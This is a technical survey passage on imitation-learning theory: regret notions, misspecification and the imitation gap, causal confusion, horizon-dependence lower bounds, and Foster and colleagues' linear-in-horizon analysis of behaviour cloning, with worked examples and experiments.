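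LOGGER-ME adds a trial run to each round. It executes a provisional mixture, queries the expert on the states it visits, and uses the answers to predict the loss before choosing that round's final mixture. The table shows how the resources required depend on the target ε for average regret, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| | LOGGER-M | With ε = 0.01 | LOGGER-ME | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
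| Rounds | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 1/ε | 100 |
| Expert labels | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Oracle calls | 1/ε⁴ | 100 million | 1/ε³ | 1 million |

The constants can be large. In both algorithms the number of labels grows with the size of the separator set to the power 1.5, so 100 separator states require 1,000 times as many labels as one. Computation is also measured in oracle calls, with no limit on how long each call takes, and the oracle has to solve the kind of problem that convex surrogates were meant to avoid. The resulting controller again switches policies at random, which DAgger had avoided. Li and Zhang left experiments to future work.

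### Using the next loss before it arrives

LOGGER-ME can predict the next loss because the losses change only gradually from one round to the next.

In *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) exploit the same regularity with the MoBIL algorithm. It trains each policy on the past losses and a prediction of the next loss's gradient, for instance from a simulator that learns from the runs so far. If the prediction were perfect, the learner would in effect choose the best policy for the past rounds and the next round combined, and its regret would be zero or negative.

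With strongly convex losses, noise-free feedback and a class of models that contains the correct one, MoBIL's average regret after N rounds is of order 1/N², compared with (ln N)/N for DAgger. Ignoring constants, this is 0.0001 instead of 0.046 after 100 rounds. This rate requires giving later rounds more weight, since the algorithm's predictions are better by then. With equal weights, the rate is only 1/N. Noisy samples or an inadequate model class also add a term of order 1/N, but even a very poor model only slows learning.

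The researchers tested MoBIL on two simulated tasks, a cart balancing a pole and a reaching arm. With the heavier weights on later rounds, useful predictions sped up learning, even for neural-network policies, which the theory doesn't cover. A learned simulator worked about as well as the true one for the cart but less well for the arm. Using the latest round's loss as the prediction often worked as well as using the true simulator, so the speedup doesn't always require a model.

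### Static and dynamic regret

The regret used so far compares the learner with one fixed policy over all rounds. Its full name is *static regret*. *Dynamic regret* compares the learner with the best policy for each round separately:

(1/N) Σ_{i=1..N} [ℓ_i(π_i) − min_{π∈Π} ℓ_i(π)].

Dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret. When Follow-the-Leader alternates on the three-state task, its average static regret is about 0.5 and its average dynamic regret is 0.99. Low dynamic regret is more useful than low static regret when no single policy suits all the training states, because dynamic regret compares each policy only with the best one for the states it visits.

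In *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019) study games in which the learner's choice determines the loss, and the loss's gradient varies continuously with that choice. They prove that making average dynamic regret vanish in these games is equivalent to finding an *equilibrium*. In imitation learning, an equilibrium is a policy for which no other available policy has a lower loss on the states it produces.

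The difficulty depends on the stability constant θ from the two-step example. In general, θ = β/κ, where β measures how fast the loss's gradient changes with the policy that generates the states. If θ is below 1, changing the policy changes its best response by a smaller amount, so repeated best responses approach the equilibrium.

In the two-step example, the best response to the number x is θx. With θ = 0.5, a learner that fits only the latest round plays 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Its dynamic regret in each round is x²/4, and the total never exceeds one third. DAgger approaches zero more slowly because the early rounds stay in its dataset. This comparison assumes that the learner sees each loss exactly. With only a few runs per round, a policy fit to the latest batch alone would be subject to all of that batch's sampling error.

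### How quickly the last policy improves

Cheng and Boots had already used θ to analyse the last policy that Follow-the-Leader produces. Let S_n be the average distance between the parameters of π_n and those of all earlier policies. Because π_n is the best fit to the old data, the average gradient of the old losses is zero at π_n. The gradient of the new loss differs from that average by at most βS_n, and the curvature of all n losses together is at least nκ. Retraining therefore moves the policy by at most θS_n/n, which leads to

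S_{n+1} ≤ (1 − (1 − θ)/n) · S_n.

If θ is below 1, S_n shrinks towards zero. After N rounds, the last policy's loss is at most a limit set by the policy class plus a term of order N^(2(θ−1)). For θ = 0.5 this term is of order 1/N, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds. For θ = 0.9 it takes 100,000 times as many. Cheng and Boots show that some problems converge this slowly, so no better general rate exists for this algorithm. If each round uses the same number of samples, m, an error of order 1/m also remains, and removing it requires larger batches as training goes on.

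For θ above 1, they analyse two fixes. One adds a penalty, such as the policy's loss on the expert's own states, to the loss with a weight λ greater than θ − 1. This multiplies the part of the bound due to the policy class's limitations by 1 + λ. For θ = 10, λ must exceed 9, so that part grows more than tenfold.

The other repair lets the expert choose each action with a fixed probability q during training. This requires q > (1 − 1/θ)^(1/T), so even for θ = 1.2 and T = 100 the expert has to choose more than 98% of the actions. The bound then includes an extra term as large as twice the maximum loss, which makes it useless. For long runs, adding a penalty to the loss is more practical.

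### Why dynamic regret is hard for mixtures

LOGGER's losses are linear in the weights, so κ is zero and the condition θ < 1 can't hold. Li and Zhang show that this obstacle is serious. If a polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee vanishing average dynamic regret for LOGGER's mixtures on every task, with a bound polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and policies, then every problem in PPAD would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm. PPAD problems always have a solution, but no efficient general method for finding one is known. The result holds even when the algorithm has enough time to examine every policy individually.

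The proof starts from a game between two players, each with a table of payoffs. A *Nash equilibrium* of the game is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and finding one is among the hardest problems in PPAD. Li and Zhang turn the payoffs into costs at the end of a three-layer imitation task, so that any mixture with low dynamic regret gives an approximate equilibrium. Cheng and colleagues proved a similar result for abstract online games in 2019, and this construction shows that the difficulty also arises in imitation learning. Given unlimited time, a learner could search a fine grid of mixtures for the equilibrium, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of policies.

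## What if no available policy can copy the expert?

A learner with no regret can still be a poor controller if even the best fixed policy does badly on the states gathered in training. The hindsight loss ε_N measures how badly, and more training doesn't necessarily reduce it.

### What the hindsight loss measures

ε_N is computed by testing every policy in the class on the states that π_1, …, π_N visited. It is therefore different from the best policy's own error rate, which depends on the states that policy visits itself.

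Suppose a run has 100 steps and begins at a fork, where the expert goes left. The left road is a motorway, and the expert chooses Left at all 99 remaining steps. The right road enters an old town with 99 junctions, where the expert would turn right at 51 and left at 48. The class contains only two policies, "always Left" and "always Right".

| Policy that drives | Its own mistakes | Mistakes of the other policy on the same states |
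|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 0 | 100 |
| Always Right | 49 | 51 |

Always Left is a perfect controller because it never enters the town. But suppose DAgger starts with always Right, which errs at the fork and at 48 junctions. Always Left would make 51 mistakes on the states that always Right visits, so every round of retraining selects always Right again. The regret is zero, ε_N is 0.49, and the controller makes 49 mistakes per run, as many as the bound allows. An engineer who saw a training loss of 0.49 would probably conclude that the class was too weak for the task.

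Letting the expert drive in the first round would solve this particular problem, because the data would come from the motorway and favour the "always Left" policy. It might not help if the expert took a third road that neither policy could follow.

ε_N can also be lower than the error rate of every available controller, as it is in the three-state task on which every proper learner fails.

### The error-reduction assumption

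Ross and colleagues' *error-reduction assumption* is that for any distribution of input states, some policy in the class has a surrogate loss of at most ε. The pooled states from N rounds form one such distribution, so ε_N can't exceed ε, whatever the learner did. As the regret and the fraction of actions the expert chooses approach zero, training finds a policy with an on-policy loss of at most ε.

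If the class contains the expert, which is called the *realizable* case, the assumption holds with ε = 0 for the 0–1 loss. A class without the expert is *misspecified*, but it can still satisfy the assumption with a small ε. For example, a task might have 100 states and a class of 100 policies, each of which differs from the expert in only one state, a different one for each policy. Any distribution over the states gives at least one state a probability of 1% or less, so the policy that errs there has a loss of at most 0.01.

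However, the assumption requires much more than one good controller. In the fork example, a perfect controller exists, but ε is 0.5 because a distribution may put half its weight on a junction where the expert turns left and half on one where the expert turns right.

If the set of states and the class of deterministic policies are finite and ε is below one half, the assumption implies, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, that some weighted majority vote of the policies matches the expert in every state. In the task with 100 states, an equal vote is enough because 99 of the 100 policies are right in each state. The assumption therefore requires that in every state at least one policy chooses the expert's action, even if no single policy does so in all of them.

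### Two ways to account for the approximation error

Li and Zhang put the approximation error into the bound instead of assuming that it is small. Let B be the class with which they compare the learner, and B₀ the class from which the learner chooses its policies. (For LOGGER, B₀ contains mixtures of the policies in B.) Take any N policies v_1, …, v_N from B₀ and pool the states they visit in equal shares, giving the distribution d̄. Then

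Bias(B, B₀, N) = max_{v_1,…,v_N ∈ B₀} min_{π∈B} E_{s∼d̄}[probability that π disagrees with the expert in s].

This is the highest hindsight loss that any sequence of policies from B₀ could produce. It requires less than the error-reduction assumption because it covers only state distributions that such policies can reach.

Their Proposition 2 concerns a policy π̂ drawn at random from the training sequence. With u as the recoverability constant, its expected extra cost satisfies

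E[J(π̂) − J(π*)] ≤ T · min{ u · Bias(B, B₀, N) + average static regret, u · Bias(B, B₀, 1) + average dynamic regret }.

The regrets are expected values, measured in cost rather than in disagreements. Both approximation terms are zero if B contains the expert. Otherwise, the term for dynamic regret is never larger than the other, because its policy can be chosen separately for each driver's states.

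When both classes in the three-state task contain only the policies "always Left" and "always Right", the dynamic approximation term is 0.01 and the static one is close to 0.5. But any learner restricted to these two policies has an average dynamic regret of at least 0.98, so the smaller approximation term doesn't give a better guarantee.

Dynamic regret doesn't help at the fork either, because Always Right is the better policy for the states it visits. Its dynamic regret is therefore zero, and the approximation term is 0.49.

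### Experts who see more than the learner

Misspecification remains even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* gives several causes. A human driver may understand a hand gesture that a car's software can't recognise, and a humanoid robot can't repeat every human movement. Even two robots of the same make and model differ because of wear and manufacturing flaws, so one may not be able to copy the other exactly.

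Hidden information is especially common when the expert is a program. In one test, Ross and colleagues trained a learner to play Super Mario Bros. from features of the game's images. Its expert was a planning program that read the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what future actions would do.

Suppose an expert driver can see over parked vans and brakes only when a child is standing behind one, which happens at one van in ten. The learner sees only the van. It minimises the 0–1 loss by never braking, so it disagrees with the expert at 10% of vans, however much data it has. A sensible driver with the learner's view would slow down at every van, but this expert has no reason to demonstrate that. Asking the expert for more labels, as DAgger does, doesn't help because the expert can still see behind the vans when it chooses them.

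Researchers call the resulting shortfall the *imitation gap* and such an expert "impossibly good". *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) credits the terms to Weihs and colleagues (2024) and Walsman and colleagues (2023).

The same problem occurs when a language model practises on its own answers and its teacher is a copy of itself that can also read a reference solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) started both student and teacher from partial answers on which the student had failed. For the smaller of the two models tested, the teacher recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases and the student in 37%. A teacher given an unrelated solution recovered only 32%, so the advantage came from the reference solution's content.

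The paper also proves that under the usual training loss, the forward KL divergence from teacher to student, the best student reproduces the teacher's probabilities averaged over everything the student can't see. If two hidden solutions are equally likely, and each makes the teacher certain of a different next word, the best student gives each word a probability of 50%. Its loss is still one bit, and it is less certain than the teacher is with either solution.

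Other researchers have measured the harm. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, cites experiments in which privileged information lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) compared teacher and student on 1,000 mathematics problems. In answers longer than 1,024 tokens, the probability the teacher assigned to words outside the student's plausible choices rose substantially over the last 40% of the text.

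One remedy is to change the expert. *RAIL* (2026) restricts the expert during training to information the student also observes. At the parked vans, such an expert would have to learn to slow down every time, which the student can copy. The method reduced the imitation gap in several test environments. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) proposes a lighter version that adjusts an existing expert once, before the student copies it. With either method, the expert may perform somewhat worse so that it is easier to imitate.

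### Does more history help?

Sometimes the policy lacks information about the past. A single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, so a policy that sees only the current image can't match an expert who remembers the last few seconds. Engineers can add earlier images or actions to the input, but the policy may then drive worse.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but is useless on the road. A policy with the dashboard masked out has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

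A 2019 driving-game experiment by Wang and colleagues provides evidence from a more realistic setting. The policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than the policy that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then searched for the right subset by running the candidate policies or by asking the expert about states where the policies disagreed. This took far fewer expert answers than DAgger, which needed hundreds to reach a similar reward on a simple car-on-a-hill task and tens of thousands on a simulated hopping robot.

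Spencer and colleagues blame finite data or a limited policy class rather than confusion about causes. When they repeated experiments of this kind with stronger optimisation and different model classes, plain cloning performed reasonably. DAgger's eventual success also supports their reading, since it adds data without any causal analysis. They agree, however, that a cause the learner can't observe would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data. The parked vans are such a case, but the brake light isn't, because the image contains everything the driver needs.

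Later work has mostly tried to stop the copying without querying the expert further. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets reliance on the previous action and trains entirely from recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) guides the policy towards the relevant parts of the image using records of where a human demonstrator looked.

### How close can training get to the best available policy?

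A class may also lack a policy that can copy the expert because the learner is too small, as when a compact language model learns from a much larger one. The natural goal is then to do nearly as well as the best policy in the class. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how close a learner can get to that policy's performance using recorded expert runs.

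They measure error over whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert produces a run x with probability P(x) and the learner with probability Q(x), the *squared Hellinger distance* between them is

D²(P, Q) = Σ_x (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

The distance is 0 if the two policies produce the same distribution of runs and 2 if they have no run in common. For deterministic policies, it is twice the probability that the learner's choice differs from the expert's at some point in an expert run. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures misspecification by this probability, taking the larger of its values in the training environment and a changed one. At the fork, the distance for always Left is 0, so the class has no misspecification by this measure, even though it doesn't contain the expert.

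Rohatgi and colleagues look for guarantees of the form

D²(learner, expert) ≤ C_apx · min_{π∈Π} D²(π, expert) + an error that vanishes with more data.

Under misspecification, the learner may depart from the expert C_apx times as often as the best available policy does. Suppose that policy departs in one run out of 1,000. Even with unlimited recordings, the learner may depart in three runs out of 1,000 if C_apx = 3, and in one run out of ten if C_apx = 100.

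In principle, the multiplier can be a constant that doesn't depend on T. A method called the ρ-estimator achieves this by comparing every pair of policies on complete runs, using a bounded score to limit the influence of any single run. But it requires solving a min-max problem over products of T probability ratios, which is impractical for large models.

The standard method trains on the logarithmic loss, which adds up a penalty from each step. The method's multiplier can be infinite if the class contains policies that give some expert action a probability of zero. Even with well-behaved probabilities, Rohatgi and colleagues construct tasks in which the best policy's squared distance from the expert is at most ε², but the trained policy's is of order Tε², up to the maximum possible value. They improve the method by cross-validation and by smoothing the loss with the expert's own action probabilities,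 but a factor of order T remains.

They also prove that a much broader family of methods can't avoid this factor, even with unlimited data and complete knowledge of the environment. The family consists of methods that choose the policy for step t using only the expert's behaviour up to step t and their own choices for earlier steps. When every step has a separate policy, this includes all methods that minimise a sum of per-step penalties. It also includes some online imitation methods, such as forward training.

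The researchers caution that in the theorem's hard task, the best policy's squared distance is only 2^(−T). For T = 100, even a hundred times that is below 10^(−28), far too small to matter in practice. The theorem also requires a proper learner and separate policies for each step, whereas DAgger normally trains one policy for all steps. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interactive methods outside the family can avoid the factor of T.

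There is also a limit on how well any fast algorithm can do, at least for *autoregressive linear models*, simplified language models that score each possible next word by a weighted sum of fixed features. If finding a hidden parity rule from noisy examples is hard, which is a standard assumption in cryptography, then no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a multiplier that grows as slowly as e^((log T)^(1−c)), for any fixed c above 0. Such functions grow more slowly than any power of T, so the result doesn't rule out a multiplier of √T. It also doesn't apply if the learner can read the expert's action probabilities, as a small model often can when its teacher is another model.

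When the vocabulary has two symbols, an algorithm that learns K steps at a time can reduce the multiplier to order T/K. Its running time is polynomial for any fixed K but rises steeply as K grows.

### What "linear in T" leaves out

An unavoidable factor of T here is different from the factor that makes the 2011 bound linear in T. In Tε_N, the hindsight loss ε_N is an error per step, and multiplying by T converts it into mistakes per run. C_apx compares two errors that are already measured over whole runs, so a multiplier of order T is an additional loss relative to the best policy.

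Suppose T is 100 and the best policy in the class makes one mistake in 1,000 runs, an on-policy loss of 0.00001 per step. If ε_N is 0.001, the 2011 bound without its regret term is one mistake in ten runs. This bound is linear in T but a hundred times the best policy's number of mistakes. The 2011 theorem does not limit this ratio, which is infinite in the fork example.

### When the expert's advice hides the right choice

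Richer feedback doesn't always solve this problem. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that can ask for the expert's cost-to-go for any action in any state. If the class contains the expert, the number of questions needed grows only polynomially with T and with the logarithm of the class size. If it doesn't, the learner may need on the order of 2^T questions to the expert or trials in a simulator, which is about a billion for T = 30. This can happen even when the best policy in the class performs as well as the expert.

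The hard task is a branching tree of left and right turns that ends in one of a huge number of final states, each with its own correct action. The expert knows all the correct final actions, so for most of the tree it can succeed after either turn and rates both equally. The learner's policies lack this information, and only one policy is certain to succeed. It follows a secret route that earns its reward just before the end. The expert's answers reveal this route only at its last junction, so the learner has to search for it.

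*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* proposes a condition called *policy completeness*, under which a practical algorithm can avoid this search. The learner must be able to improve its performance, but it doesn't have to copy the expert's actions. The error term ε_Π measures how far the policy class falls short of this condition. It is the largest gap, over all policies in the class and all candidate reward functions, between how much the best possible actions would improve on a policy in the expert's states and how much of that improvement another policy in the class could achieve.

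The researchers' algorithm infers a reward function from recorded expert runs and practises starting from states in those recordings. With unlimited recordings, its extra cost is at most Tε_Π plus terms that further training can reduce. The misspecification term, Tε_Π, is linear in T only if ε_Π stays below a constant, and in the worst case ε_Π can be as large as T.

Practising from the expert's states can also waste effort. A humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point. The researchers therefore recommend adding starting states that the learner can reach, for instance from mediocre runs by a robot with the same body.

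## Can recorded demonstrations alone give a linear bound?

If the policy class contains the expert, recorded demonstrations may be enough for a linear bound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that behaviour cloning with a standard loss function has a bound linear in T, provided that the expert is deterministic and one policy serves all time steps. For more than a decade before that, theorists had mostly treated quadratic growth as an unavoidable result of training without an interactive expert.

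Their bound contains the *reward range* R, an upper limit on the total reward of one run. If a delivery robot earns 1 for arriving and nothing otherwise, its rewards are *sparse* and R = 1, however long the trip takes. If a car can earn up to 1 at every step for staying in its lane, its rewards are *dense* and R = T. Because these results use rewards instead of costs, J(π) now means expected total reward, and the learner's shortfall is J(π*) − J(π̂).

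### Counting runs instead of steps

Suppose the expert drives while the learner only picks the action it would take in each state. Let ρ be the probability that the two differ at least once during the run. If the learner drives instead and the expert only picks, the probability of a disagreement is still ρ, because until the first disagreement both choose the same action in every state, and it makes no difference whose choice moves the car.

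In symbols, the probability that a run passes through the states s_1, …, s_T and that both policies choose the actions a_1, …, a_T is

E · ∏_{t=1..T} π*(a_t | s_t) · π̂(a_t | s_t),

where E is the probability that the environment produces these states in response to these actions. Exchanging π* and π̂ leaves the product unchanged. Adding it up over all possible runs gives the probability of complete agreement, 1 − ρ, which is therefore the same whoever drives.

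Runs of complete agreement earn both policies the same reward. In the remaining runs the expert earns at most R and the learner at least 0, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Rρ.

In the three-state example, a wrong first action leads to a state that earns nothing. With T = 100, the cloned policy's error rate per step is a hundred times higher on its own states than on the expert's, but the share of runs with any disagreement is 0.1 whether the policy or the expert is acting. R is 99 because the first step earns nothing, so the new inequality limits the shortfall to 9.9, which is exactly the actual shortfall.

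### From recordings to a guarantee

It remains to make ρ small using only recordings. If all policies in the class are deterministic, the learner can simply pick one that reproduces every recorded action. A policy that would disagree with the expert in 1% of runs has a chance of only 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, of matching 1,000 independent recordings. In general, a policy with disagreement probability ρ matches n recordings with probability at most e^(−ρn). For a class of |Π| policies, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the data has

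ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Multiplying by R gives a bound on the shortfall that depends on the horizon T only through R and the size of the class.

Neural networks usually output probabilities, and engineers train them on the *logarithmic loss*, or log loss:

π̂ = argmin_{π∈Π} Σ_{i=1..n} Σ_{t=1..T} log(1/π(a_t^i | s_t^i)),

where s_t^i and a_t^i are the state and action at step t of recording i. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 at that step, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Adding up the losses over a run multiplies the probabilities, so the total measures how likely the policy was to make all of the expert's choices in that run. The environment's own randomness affects every policy's likelihood equally. Minimising log loss is therefore *maximum likelihood* estimation, which selects the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable.

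Statisticians have known for a long time how fast such estimates converge. With D² as the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of whole runs, the guarantee is

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Each run counts as one sample, however many steps it has. For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues show that ρ is at most 4D², even if the learner's policy is random. Combining these results, they obtain

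J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

For a million policies, 10,000 recordings and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.014R, which is 0.014 for the delivery robot and 1.4 for a car on a 100-step drive. If the drive doubles to 200 steps, doubling the number of recordings keeps the bound at 1.4.

Two earlier papers obtained similar but more limited results. In 2021 Rajaraman and colleagues also obtained linear growth, by minimising a measure of disagreement over whole runs, for deterministic policies that are linear in given features. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) used the KL divergence between whole runs to analyse cloning with the log loss. According to Foster and colleagues, its guarantees still grow with T when the same policy is used at every step, and they require every action's probability to stay above some minimum.

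### How both bounds can be true

The T²ε theorem uses ε, the learner's average error rate per step on the expert's states, while the new bound uses ρ, the share of runs that contain any error. By the union bound, ρ is at most Tε, so the shortfall bound Rρ is at most RTε, which is T²ε for dense rewards. The new inequality therefore implies the old theorem, which is weaker because ε doesn't reflect how the errors are spread over runs.

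Suppose that T and R are both 100 and the learner disagrees with the expert in one expert run out of 100.

| Wrong steps in each affected run | ε | T²ε | Rρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

The older analysis of cloning combined two inequalities. The first bounds ε by order log(|Π|/δ)/n, given n recordings, and the second bounds the shortfall by RTε. Each is tight for some tasks, as Foster and colleagues point out. But the first is tight when errors come in long series, as in the second row, and the second is tight when a single early error ruins the run, as in the first row. Substituting the first into the second gives T² log(|Π|/δ)/n for dense rewards, which combines two worst cases that can't occur together.

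An engineer with complete held-out recordings can therefore get a tighter bound than T²ε by multiplying R by the fraction of runs in which the policy makes any error.

### One policy for all steps, or one for each

The log|Π| term in the new bound can itself grow in proportion to T. Consider a task with S states and A actions. A deterministic policy that ignores the time picks one of A actions in each state, so there are A^S such policies and log|Π| is S log A. If the policy may use a different rule at every step, there are A^(ST) policies and log|Π| is T times as large. With 50 states, three actions and 100 steps, log|Π| is about 55 in the first case and about 5,500 in the second.

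Foster and colleagues call the first arrangement *parameter sharing*. The same parameters determine the policy's behaviour at every step, though the policy may still depend on the time. A car controller with one set of network weights shares parameters, while forward training doesn't, because it trains a separate policy for each step. Almost all practical imitation learning uses parameter sharing, including language models. Their standard training is log-loss cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, R is 1, so the bound doesn't explicitly depend on the answer's length.

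Some researchers have suggested that next-token prediction inevitably causes errors to accumulate in long texts. Foster and colleagues think the errors seen in practice are more likely to come from difficulty in making D² small, for example because of the architecture, data or optimiser.

When each time step has its own policy, the shortfall can grow quadratically with the horizon. Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that for tasks with S states, no learner can guarantee a shortfall below order ST²/n from n runs, even if it chooses its own actions and queries the expert during the runs. The learner has no data on what the expert would do or where each action leads in states that never came up in training. In the tasks used for the proof, one wrong guess in such a state causes losses for the rest of the run. This lower bound matches cloning's guarantee, so DAgger can't improve on it in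 the worst case. Interaction helps when the expert can recover from mistakes. In that case, Foster and colleagues' bound for a log-loss version of DAgger with separate policies replaces R with the recoverability constant u.

A learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to actions can also do better. MIMIC-MD, a method from Rajaraman and colleagues, copies the expert in states that appear in the recordings and elsewhere chooses actions that bring its distribution of states close to the expert's. Its shortfall is at most of order ST^(3/2)/n, which for T = 100 is a tenth of cloning's bound. No method can get below order ST/n, even with this knowledge.

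### What no learner can beat

For dense rewards and a shared policy, the new bound is of order T log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues use a task with two states and two candidate policies to prove that the T/n factor is unavoidable.

Suppose each drive takes place entirely in clear weather or entirely in fog, and fog has a probability of 1/n. The two candidates behave identically in clear weather. In fog one turns on the low beams and the other the high beams, and the car earns 1 for each foggy step on which it uses the expert's setting. If n is large, there is a 37% chance that none of the n training runs is foggy. The learner then has to guess, and on average over the two possible experts it is wrong on half the steps of a foggy run. Its expected shortfall is therefore at least

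(1/n) · 0.37 · T/2 ≈ 0.18 T/n.

Recoverability doesn't help, because u is already 1 in this task. A wrong setting adds 1 to the loss, and the expert would correct it at the next step. Asking the expert questions doesn't help either, since the learner can't make fog appear. Foster and colleagues prove nearly the same limit when n counts only the runs in which the learner asks the expert a question.

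Under the same assumptions, the paper's bound for DAgger is of order uT log|Π|/n, which is no better than cloning's unless u is below 1. Without further assumptions about the policy class, no interactive method can guarantee faster learning than cloning on every problem, though one may still learn much faster on particular problems.

### When the expert chooses at random

Suppose a human driver chooses between a coast road and an inland road at the start of each run, taking each with probability close to one half. One road earns a reward of 1 at every step and the other earns 0. The learner doesn't know which is which, so it can only try to match the driver's probabilities.

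With 10,000 recordings, the observed frequency is typically off by about 0.005, which shifts the learner's expected reward by 0.5 over 100 steps. Over 200 steps the shift is 1, and reducing it to 0.5 takes 40,000 recordings, four times as many. Querying the expert interactively would only provide more tosses of the same coin.

Foster and colleagues generalise this example into a lower bound. They use σ² to measure how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. At each step, the chosen action's expected future reward may differ from the average over the expert's possible choices, and σ² is the sum over all steps of the expected square of this difference. For dense rewards and any σ² between T and T², they construct a task with only two candidate policies. On this task, every learner, interactive or not, falls short of the expert by at least order √(σ²/n) with probability at least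 1/8.

Cloning with the log loss comes close to this limit. Its shortfall is at most of order

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R log(n) · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero, so the bound is the earlier one with an extra log n. Since σ² never exceeds R², the bound for a task with sparse rewards still has no explicit dependence on T. For dense rewards, the growth with T depends on how long each choice affects the reward. If the driver instead picks one of two lanes at every step, and each choice affects only that step's reward, then σ² is at most T. The 10,000 recordings now contain a million choices, so the learner's typical error over 100 steps is 0.05 instead of 0.5. To keep the error at 0.05 on longer drives, the number of recordings must grow in proportion to T.

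The table shows how the number of recordings must grow with T to keep the guaranteed shortfall fixed. It ignores logarithms and assumes that the size of the policy class at each step is fixed.

| | Deterministic, shared policy | Deterministic, separate policies | Stochastic, shared policy | Stochastic, separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards (R = 1) | no growth | T | no growth | T |
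| Dense rewards (R = T) | T | T² | T² | T³ |

Foster and colleagues state the first three columns, and the last follows from setting log|Π| proportional to T in their bound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives the two dense rates for shared policies, T log|Π|/n for a deterministic expert and T√(log|Π|/n) for a stochastic one. Both grow linearly with T for a fixed number of recordings, but they differ in how much data it takes to offset that growth.

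For stochastic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues bound cloning's average shortfall over many training sets. In tasks with S states and separate policies, their bound is of order ST² log(n)/n, without a square root. This looks better than the table allows because it is an average. On the two roads, a learner that copies the observed frequency earns more than the expert about as often as it earns less, so its average shortfall is zero, but a single trained controller is still typically off by 0.5. Foster and colleagues doubt that the faster average rate extends beyond small, finite tasks.

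### Four experiments

Foster and colleagues tested experimentally whether the shortfall depends on T. In each test, a trained network served as the expert. The learner started from random weights but had the same architecture, so its policy class contained the expert. They scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 per run on average. Under the theory, the shortfall should then stay flat as T grows, which corresponds to linear growth when the reward can be as high as 1 at every step.

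In the physics simulation Walker2d, a stick figure has to walk to the right. The expert was a small network made deterministic by always playing the average of its action distribution. The learner's shortfall hardly changed as the researchers lengthened the runs from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, where the policy sees only the screen, the shortfall fell slightly. The researchers suspect this is because longer runs contain more examples. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't rule out such an improvement.

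In the third task, Car, a car moves forward one row of a grid per step and can change lanes to avoid obstacles. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing if it collides. The shortfall on this task rose slightly with T.

It rose clearly in Dyck, a language task in which the learner, a small transformer, receives the beginning of a sequence with three kinds of brackets and has to complete it in exactly T symbols, closing every bracket in the right order. For example, "([()]){}" is valid, but "([)]" isn't. A valid sequence earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, so R is constant. The transformer shares its parameters across steps.

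Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the expert's growing complexity. Longer sequences are harder to complete, so the class must be larger to contain a good expert. They measured complexity roughly, by multiplying the sizes of the expert's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product increased substantially with T in Dyck and only a little in Car, matching the pattern in the shortfalls. This evidence is indirect because length and complexity increased together in both tasks.

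*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes a related effect when the policy class is fixed. Two policies may behave identically for the first 20 steps of every recorded run but differ at step 50. With longer recordings, the learner therefore has to choose among more policies that can be told apart, which can require more data.

Squared error did about as well as log loss on Walker2d and Car, but on Beamrider the researchers couldn't get it to train, even with 500 recordings. Under squared error, the loss on held-out Walker2d data also predicted performance less well, since some policies with almost the same loss earned very different rewards. The estimated Hellinger distance still tracked reward well.

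None of the four tests compares cloning with DAgger, but Foster and colleagues note that the experiments usually cited in DAgger's favour seldom isolate the effect of the loss function. Ross and colleagues, for example, used the hinge loss in 2011.

### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation requires the class to contain the expert. If the best available policy still errs at some rate per step, multiplying that rate by RT brings the extra factor back. A bound without that factor is possible only if the approximation error is small over whole runs, as measured by the χ² divergence, a stricter distance. Recordings can also be uninformative when the expert mostly does things the learner can't. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) constructs such tasks, where the number of recordings needed is inversely proportional to how often the expert gives an answer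 that the learner could also give.

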